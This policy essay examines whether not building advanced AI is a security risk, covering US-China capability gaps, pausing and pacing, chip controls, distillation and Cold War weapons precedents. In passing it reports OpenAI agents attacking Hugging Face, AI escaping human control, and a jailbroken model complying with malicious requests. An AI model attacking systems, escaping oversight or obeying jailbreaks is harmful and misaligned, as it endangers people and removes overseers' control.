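# Arguments that not developing advanced AI is itself a security risk

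## What the claim says

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means today's most capable AI systems and their successors, up to systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Since at least 2023, critics have asked the few companies that build such systems, most of them in the United States and China, to slow down or stop, because they fear that the technology could do catastrophic harm. Some strategists, officials, AI developers and security practitioners argue that deciding not to build advanced AI, or to build it more slowly, is also dangerous, because a hostile state may build it first, attackers may use AI against people who lack equal tools, and catastrophes that AI might have helped prevent may happen.

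By September 2026, the claim that not developing advanced AI is itself a security risk was central to American policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down and called building AI too fast reckless, but he also wrote that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A day later, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Amodei and Trump disagree about speed, but neither thinks that the United States could safely leave the field to others.

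In this dispute, "the frontier" means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of surpassing them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology and programming, and can use a computer and the internet as a remote worker would. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field.

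Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It differs from capability, since a badly misaligned system may be too weak to do much damage. After OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, Amodei worried that a more capable swarm, no worse aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but people can often retrain or switch off a misaligned system long before that happens. OpenAI's leaders argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became smart enough relative to people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

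### The argument in steps

Politicians and executives mostly state the claim in a phrase. As premises and a conclusion it runs:

1. Advanced AI gives its holders power over others, or protection against dangers.
2. If we do not build it, others will, or the dangers it would have protected us from will persist.
3. The resulting harm is a harm to security (coercion by a hostile state, say, or the collapse of systems that people depend on) and more than a missed benefit.
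4. That harm may exceed the harm of building advanced AI.
5. So not developing advanced AI is itself a security risk, and possibly the greater one.

Power and protection are different goods, but the opening premise treats them as the same. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports that the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said in March 2026 that the nation leading in AI would become the preeminent military power. This kind of power is relative, so a country has it only while it stays ahead. Protection doesn't always depend on being ahead. A hospital that uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software is safer whether or not its country leads the field. Someone who wants power therefore has a reason to race, while someone who wants protection has a reason to secure access to AI, which is a much weaker demand.

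The claim also depends on who "we" are. If only one company or country refuses to build advanced AI, others may well build it. If everyone refuses, the only risk from not building is that existing dangers persist. An advocate who cites rivals as an objection to a worldwide halt must therefore mean that some of them would cheat. That may be true, but it is a claim about verification and needs its own evidence.

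The premise about security narrows the claim more than it seems to. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, forgoing it would be a terrible loss, but not a security harm in the ordinary sense. Of the two consequences of not building AI that he names, only the one about authoritarian powers plainly belongs to the claim. Counting every preventable death as a failure of security would make the premise true by definition, and we would learn much less from the conclusion.

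The argument also compares the risk of not building advanced AI with the risk of building it. If the first three premises are true, not building carries risks of its own, which is enough to undermine a simple appeal to the precautionary principle (the family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely). To recommend building, advocates must show that the risk of not building does exceed the risk of building, not just that it may, and they can't do that without estimating how dangerous building is. They differ widely on that danger. Trump suggested that winning would itself help to address the risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build and how societies govern, and that the right choices can make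 it very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has made a similar commitment to go without superintelligence altogether rather than give up human control of the future to get it. Both developers therefore accept the argument only if people can keep control of what they build.

Critics doubt the condition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risk acceptable. An essay in TIME attacks the comparison to an arms race more directly, arguing that one side can win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. If that is the likely outcome, the argument fails at its fourth premise even though the first three are true, because a country that outran its rival would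 fall under the control of an AI, which would be worse than foreign domination.

### Five choices

Proposals for restraining AI range from never building it to holding a finished model back for a few months, and the debate often treats them as one. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that in the week of Amodei's first essay the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and he agrees with Johnson in opposing one. He considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Journalists also confuse the options. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model (the first large stage of training) at least six weeks late. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,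 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called this a training delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, first wrote that the company was holding off releasing the model, and described the delay to pretraining only further down. The claim applies differently to delaying training and delaying release.

**Forgoing** means deciding not to develop advanced AI at all. The claim is strongest here because a permanent refusal gives rivals unlimited time to catch up and leaves any danger that only AI could remove in place for good. Actual proposals tend to be narrower. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe proposes holding off on artificial general intelligence, a system competent in every domain, until safety and governance catch up, and putting the money into "tool AI" and defensive systems under binding global safeguards.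 To answer him, an advocate of the claim must show that more limited tools would protect people too little, or that the safeguards would not be binding in practice.

**A pause by one country** is a temporary halt to training more capable models while rivals carry on. Whether the country keeps its lead depends on the size of the lead and the length of the halt. Suppose country A is eight months ahead of country B, and B makes one month of progress every month whatever A does. A would still be two months ahead after a six-month pause, but four months behind after a twelve-month one. The argument against pausing is therefore weak for the shorter pause and strong for the longer one, and people who use it should be able to say how long a pause a given lead allows. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Qian reports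 in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no one seemed to have a clear answer. Without a figure, the argument rules out every pause, however large the lead, including pauses that would leave the leader in front.

A joint pause removes the fear of a rival's lead for as long as the rivals comply. Two objections remain, that a rival might train AI in secret and that the pause delays whatever protection AI would have brought. Both grow stronger with time, so a one-year joint pause is much easier to defend than one without an end date.

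**Pacing** means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. If country A in the invented example goes at half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so its eight-month lead lasts sixteen months. Amodei accepts a limit of this kind, writing that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian regimes before unpaced Chinese projects pull ahead. But the arithmetic assumes that B's speed does not depend on A's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers make part of their progress by learning from American models and methods, and so would slow down too. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories took a still milder position in a July 2026 letter, quoted in Reece (2026), which says that society "may need the option to buy time".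 The claim hardly applies to this position, because a country that only prepares to slow down has not yet given up any of its lead.

**Withholding release** while research continues does not slow the growth of capabilities, which is why ChinaTalk distinguishes it from pacing. It probably preserves a country's lead and might even widen it, since foreign developers have fewer new models to learn from. It can still set a company back. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had likely lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But a company's competitors include firms from its own country, and a state loses little when one of its firms overtakes another. Defenders have a stronger complaint, because they could have used the model to find holes in their own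 systems. That complaint is weaker if attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere, since withholding then denies the capability to both sides.

### Whose security

"Security" in this debate can mean the safety of a state, of computer users and the infrastructure they rely on, or of humanity as a whole. Each meaning leads to a different version of the argument.

When Johnson said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Rejects Calls To Slow AI Development Amid Race With China*, he meant a threat to the United States. Anthropic takes the same side in a 2026 policy paper on the two countries, which argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing and deploying AI. This argument about a rival's lead concerns the security of one side, so a Chinese official who fears American power can use the same reasoning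 to argue that Beijing should pull ahead. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the *Global Times* saw little difference between Americans who want to slow down and those who do not, because they thought both camps aimed to contain China. A state can also gain on its rival while everyone, including its own citizens, becomes less safe, for instance if the race leads its developers to skip the work that would keep their systems under control.

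One strand of the argument holds that advanced AI is needed to defend hospitals, banks, power grids and anyone with a computer against attackers. OpenAI used this argument in a November 2026 post, quoted by Landymore, that called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and listed defence against cyber threats among the things that AI already strengthens. Amodei likewise expects AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The argument is somewhat circular, since much of the danger comes from the technology that is supposed to meet it, and defenders would need advanced AI far less if nobody had built it. Its strength comes from the existence of capable models, some of which attackers can obtain. That makes it a better argument for equipping defenders now than for having started to build advanced AI, and it does not by itself show that defenders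 need every further advance at the frontier.

The last strand concerns humanity's security against other catastrophes, such as pandemics, nuclear war or an asteroid strike. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, but also expects AI to help people face such risks, for example by helping them to anticipate dangers and negotiate agreements. This argument doesn't depend on having a rival, so it is the only one of the three that can count against a joint halt that every government honours. It is also the least urgent. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is small, a two-year delay adds little risk, and a society might reasonably accept that in exchange for safer AI, but a refusal lasting centuries would add far more.

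## The danger of a rival's lead

Americans who oppose slowing AI usually have China in mind. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that the United States must keep "a decisive lead" because it could not risk a future in which Beijing dominates AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. A rival with a better model would still have to take several more steps to dominate another country, and each of them could fail.

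### From better models to coercion

A rival government with more capable AI models could put a new capability to use in cyber operations within weeks, because an attacker needs little besides the model and computers to run it on. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

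A lead in AI would take longer to affect weapons and industry. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in military technology generally. This assumes that countries are held back by a lack of research. If a country instead lacks factories, electricity or trained soldiers, it will get better designs faster than it can put them to use.

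These gains become national power only if the leader uses its models widely and its rival cannot easily offset the advantage. To coerce its rival, the leader also needs an edge so large that the rival can neither resist nor retaliate, and it must recognise that edge while it lasts and want to exploit it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so for either to coerce the other, its AI lead would have to threaten the other's nuclear weapons or let it apply pressure too mild to provoke their use.

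A lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the dominant view in Washington's AI circles is that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence will gain such an advantage, perhaps permanently. The essay suggests that a strategy built on this belief concentrates too much on one kind of competition. A rival's lead could also be dangerous without being decisive. For example, a state able to black out a few ports during a crisis might win concessions without overpowering anyone. Advocates tend not to keep these two dangers separate, although a modest lead might be enough to win concessions and only an enormous one would be enough to overpower all rivals.

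Anthropic also fears automated repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which has limited how much they can repress, and powerful AI may remove that limit. This harm is serious, but an American lead would do little to prevent it, because a government could automate surveillance of its own citizens with models several months behind the best.

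### Whether a lost lead can be recovered

Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, argues that losing the lead in AI would be worse than losing it in earlier weapons. Thiessen (2026) gives his reasoning in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. With AI, each generation helps to build the next, so the country with the better models also improves faster. A country that falls behind may therefore find it impossible to "ever catch up".

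An example with invented numbers shows how much of this follows from AI building AI. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to raise its models from level 1 to level 2, six more to reach level 4 and three more to reach level 8, because each generation speeds up work on the next. Country A starts six months before country B on the same path. When A reaches level 2, B is halfway there. When A reaches level 8, nine months later, B has not yet reached level 4. Self-improvement has raised A's level from less than double B's to more than double, although B still reaches every level six months after A.

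B loses for good only if something else happens. A might use the months when it is far ahead to sabotage or coerce B, or it might improve faster at every level because it has more chips or money. Anthropic makes the second argument: a developer with more computing power ("compute") can run more experiments, so it finds more improvements to its methods and gets more out of each chip. This is a better argument than Brose's, but the advantage it describes belongs to the United States, which has far more chips than China. If China briefly took the lead, it would lack the chips that could make the lead permanent. And if progress slowed for everyone at some level, whoever was behind would catch up.

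So far, followers have kept up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to fourteen months from 2023 to the end of 2025. That isn't strong evidence that followers will continue to keep up, because AI did much less of the research in those years than Brose and Anthropic expect it to do soon.

Brose concludes that "we cannot slow down", but his premise supports a narrower claim, that a country must not fall behind. A country could slow down without falling behind if it used up only part of its lead, though it would have a smaller margin for error. Whether the smaller margin is worth accepting depends on how large the lead is.

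### How large the lead is

Public descriptions of the gap between the US and China are hard to reconcile. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially", in a clip played on a podcast by the think tank Brookings. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap in model performance "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).

Some organisations have tried to express the gap in months. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured skill at hacking. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the careers and research organisation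 80,000 Hours, gives a later estimate.

| Source | Models compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, general capability | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed, cyber skills only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
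| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American, dozens of tests | Late 2026 | About 6.5 months |

Two of the rows compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies also release some, and Anthropic reports that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models private. The gap between open and closed models is therefore only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

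The estimated gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's choice of tests put its V4 model about two months behind American models, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which developers are less likely to have trained on. To estimate the gap, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance of success to be σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. It estimates the abilities from the test results, then draws a trend line through each country's leading models.

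CAISI's scores also show that the gap can seem to vanish when both countries' models near the top of a test, because the test can no longer measure the difference between them. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives Stanford's figure for the gap as 2.7%. This is a difference in scores, and nobody can convert it into months without knowing how fast scores were rising.

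AISI's estimate matters most for security because it concerns a capability that attackers could use immediately. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

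A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, was still well short of that jump in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and never wrote an attack that let it run arbitrary code, whereas the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete the whole company attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders.

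The gap may widen and narrow in a regular pattern. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes cycles in which one laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and catch up. It finds that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation. Americans will therefore find an estimate of the gap reassuring if it is made just after a jump and alarming if it is made a few months later.

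The size of the lead also depends on how it is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models appear at irregular intervals and rarely have equal scores, so matching a Chinese model to the nearest American one can overstate or understate the delay. Smooth trend lines, such as CAISI's, avoid this. All the estimates in the table measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long China will take to reach today's American level, which may be longer or shorter if either side changes speed. Six or seven months is a reasonable figure for late 2026, but it is not precise enough to support a claim that a delay of a particular number of months would lose the lead.

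### Why the lead is smaller than the chips suggest

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. It says that compute alone would leave China about thirteen months behind, but the measured gap is about half that.

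China gets much of its AI computing power from American chips, and 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent time on chips in other countries, which American export rules allow. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model there on rented servers and fly home with it.

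Distillation is another reason. A developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap between the United States and China, as much as quadrupling China's supply of chips would.

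That estimate is disputed. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that answers from stronger models give a new reasoning model a good start, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Even 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips, and Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class. If the gap is smaller than the difference in chips would suggest, the cause might be copying, good engineering or both. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the copying explanation, since it wants governments to punish the copying of its own products.

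The dispute matters because it determines how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's claim that China would slow down too assumes that Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, in which case each American advance also speeds them up. If Beren is right, an American pause would slow China less, and the lead would shrink faster. Attributing China's progress mostly to copying therefore weakens the case against pausing.

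A country can protect its lead without building faster. 80,000 Hours reports that after Washington threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. It also notes that David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, said that "every month counts" against China while he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. Those sales may have had other justifications, such as keeping foreign developers dependent on American technology. But an official who believed that a few months could decide the contest would surely want to stop China from renting the chips needed to win it.

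Open release also brings Chinese technology into the United States. *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (The Free Press, 2026) says that companies including Airbnb and Coinbase now run Chinese open-weight models, and that this deprives American developers of income they need for their next breakthrough. It calls this theft. Even if that is fair, the harm to security is indirect and depends on whether lost sales reduce investment, which the article puts at about $700 billion in 2026.

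### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper combines these concerns in two imagined versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, made distillation harder and sped up its own use of AI. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Democracies use that time to write the rules for AI. Their advantage deters aggression, attracts allies and gives them leverage over Beijing.

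In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up for that by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure, while cheap Chinese data centres and models spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there.

The second scenario is already close to the measured position in late 2026, with China about six months behind. Its danger comes from a nearly equal rival. Anthropic's summary mentions that China might overtake the United States, but in the full scenario China does not win a decisive strategic advantage. The paper therefore offers little support for the view that the United States is close to permanent defeat.

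The scenarios also don't test what would happen if American developers slowed down. They differ mainly in whether the US government controls chips and copying, which it could do at any pace of development. Anthropic's paper therefore supports export controls much better than it supports rapid development.

Another reason Anthropic wants a large lead is that a close race encourages developers to release models without careful testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. This seems plausible, but a large lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to be more careful. Brose treats the whole lead as something the United States must keep. On that view, developers with a two-year lead would feel no freer to be careful than developers with a six-month one.

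### Using AI and leading in AI

A country can have the best models and use them badly. McDonald and Burrows argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than who trains the most powerful model. McGee worries in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots* that American companies are betting on superintelligence while Chinese ones apply "good enough" AI to manufacturing and logistics, where China is already strong. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and also leads in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford index. An article in The Cipher Brief says a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using AI to speed up military operations.

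Anthropic accepts that a lead in AI depends on adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability as well as the quality of models, and concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. It still considers the quality of models most important because better models drive the other factors. The White House's AI Action Plan also uses a broader measure than the best model, promising economic and military benefits to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", as quoted by the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026).

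Which side is right probably depends on the use. A small team with a model that finds software flaws no one else can find could do great damage before the rest of its country has adopted AI. In a factory, the gain comes from installing thousands of machines and retraining the people who work with them, so a model six months newer may make little difference. The danger of a rival's lead in models is therefore most credible in cyber operations and weaker in industry, where China could take the lead even if American models remained better. In such fields, a pause in training new models would set the United States back less than advocates of speed assume, provided that companies and the armed forces kept adopting the models they already had.

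### Racing without rules

Opponents of regulation often appeal to fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The article acknowledges that some people who make the argument believe it, while others want contracts or looser rules. Such motives don't show that the argument is wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence.

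In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that AI creates real national security problems and asks whether deregulation solves them. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that faster development produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows development substantially, and that the lead makes a country safer. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

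He tests the third assumption over three periods:

- In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and misinformation produced by machines at great scale. Deregulation removes the tools for containing them, such as checks on where content came from, duties to disclose the use of AI, and liability for harm.
- In the medium term, he fears that advanced models will guide groups with modest resources through making a biological weapon, from increasing a pathogen's virulence to spreading it through the air. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and evaluating models for such risks would help to prevent this, and deregulation would dismantle both.
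- In the long term, competition to build artificial general intelligence rewards developers for neglecting safety. Without regulation, governments would lack the means to keep such systems under human control.

One reply to the first two is that American rules cannot stop an attacker from using a foreign model if AI capabilities spread as quickly as Abiri says. According to Anthropic, CAISI found that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests. But the reply does not apply to DNA screening, because a laboratory that screens orders can refuse a dangerous one whichever country's model helped to design it. It does apply to rules on the safety of American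 models, which protect people only from those models and from copies that inherit their abilities without their safeguards.

Abiri's long-term argument is harder to answer because, like the TIME essay's objection to racing, it applies no matter who builds the system first. But he attacks building AI without rules, and doesn't show that a country would be safer if it gave up advanced AI. Someone who fears a Chinese lead could accept his whole critique and still favour fast but regulated development. How far competition would push out that regulation depends on the incentives in a race.

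### The view from Beijing and from smaller countries

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer dates American fears of losing the AI race to that plan. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government, through programmes such as the "AI Plus" initiative, rather than build artificial general intelligence. Chinese military and security agencies have also long sought AI for attack and defence. If this account is right, the two countries are not quite competing for the same thing. But China's plans could change as models improve, and civilian research produces capabilities that an army can use.

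From Beijing's perspective, a rival already has a dangerous lead. The United States has better models and many times more chips, and uses export controls to preserve that advantage. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 is the one a Chinese official would fear. Waller writes in *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* that "We can afford no peer competitor in AI, let alone a dominant foe." A Chinese strategist who took that at face value would conclude that the United States means to prevent even equality, and would have good reason to speed up China's AI development.

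A middle power such as Brazil or Canada is unlikely to lead in AI whatever it does, so its main worry is depending on a leader. In 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected partners, so a government outside that group had to wait for a tool that others were already using to repair their software. Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, offer some independence. AISI notes that users can run them privately, adapt them and keep them even if the developer wants to withdraw them. But anyone can also remove their safeguards. A middle power therefore has more to gain from reliable access and stronger defences than from a victory by either the United States or China, and might reasonably prefer that neither gets far enough ahead to dictate terms.

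## Earlier weapons decisions made on the same argument

Governments that feared a rival's lead in a new weapon have mostly responded by building the weapon themselves. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, generalized from this record in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), written with Graham Allison, a Harvard professor of government. He claimed that no great power that feared a rival might use a new technology to threaten its survival has ever "forgone developing that technology for itself". Kissinger and Allison used the claim to explain why proposals to pause or abolish AI would fail. Allison later quoted it in *The National Insecurity of AI*, alongside the separate point that American security experts almost unanimously want their country to stay ahead in AI.

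The claim describes what states have done, and they may have been wrong to do it. It is also compatible with considerable restraint. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish agreements that keep states away from a technology from those that ban a weapon, cap its numbers or regulate its use. Most of the nuclear agreements that Kissinger and Allison praise are caps on weapons that both superpowers already had. Giving up a technology before anyone has it is much rarer. Five decisions between 1942 and 1972 show what governments feared when they considered restraint, and how often those fears were justified.

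### The German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German government began a uranium research programme in April 1939. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) recounts that American scientists later warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be two years ahead. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He correctly assumed that German physicists understood the possibilities as well as his own colleagues did, but he was wrong to assume that their government would draw the same conclusion. In the same year that the United States moved from research to production, German officials decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare.

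By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to rely on that until someone had accounted for every report to the contrary. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, searched for German nuclear research as the Allies advanced. In Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research.

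The 1942 decision to build an atomic bomb was reasonable, since Germany might well have built one and the United States had nothing comparable to respond with. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted proof that no German bomb existed, which is almost impossible to get from outside a country, and work continued after the original reason for it had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that there was no race with Germany. The United States then used the bomb against Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

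The Manhattan Project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Soviet spies passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017).

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested that copy in August 1949. American intelligence had thought a test unlikely before 1953, so this time officials had underestimated their rival. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed regaining the lead by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in heavy hydrogen, and could be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone.

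The Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort, although its members gave such an effort a better than even chance of success within five years. They disagreed about what the United States should promise:

- Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. To the objection that the Soviets might build it anyway, they replied that an American programme would not deter them from doing so. If the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.
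- Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge. They thought that the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors, and they too relied on the existing stockpile if someone cheated.

Unlike the argument about retaliation, the hope of setting an example required trust in Stalin. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the episode in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found that Oppenheimer and his allies never gave solid reasons for that hope. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see why the Soviets would follow the example, and supported going ahead.

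The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Harry Truman that the United States could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb, and that American abstention "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the bomb for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, they nodded, and he said that then "we have no choice". In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The scientists had already granted that the Soviets might succeed. Their argument was about how much harm would follow from a Soviet bomb, which, on Bundy's account, the meeting did not discuss.

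The Soviets were indeed trying to build a hydrogen bomb, and their physicists had worked out a layered design by 1949. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that Soviet leaders discussed speeding up the work within four days of Truman's directive and formally ordered it on 26 February. Truman's announcement probably hastened a programme that would have gone ahead anyway. The Nuclear Museum attributes that programme to the need to counter a perceived "American threat", the same reasoning Truman had applied to the Soviets.

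Four tests show how the race that followed progressed. In a two-stage bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. This design allows almost unlimited explosive power.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield in megatons | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 | Two-stage, about 80 tons, not a usable weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s | 0.4 | Layered, small enough for an aircraft, hard to enlarge |
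| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 | Two-stage, easily adapted for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 | Two-stage, small enough for an aircraft |

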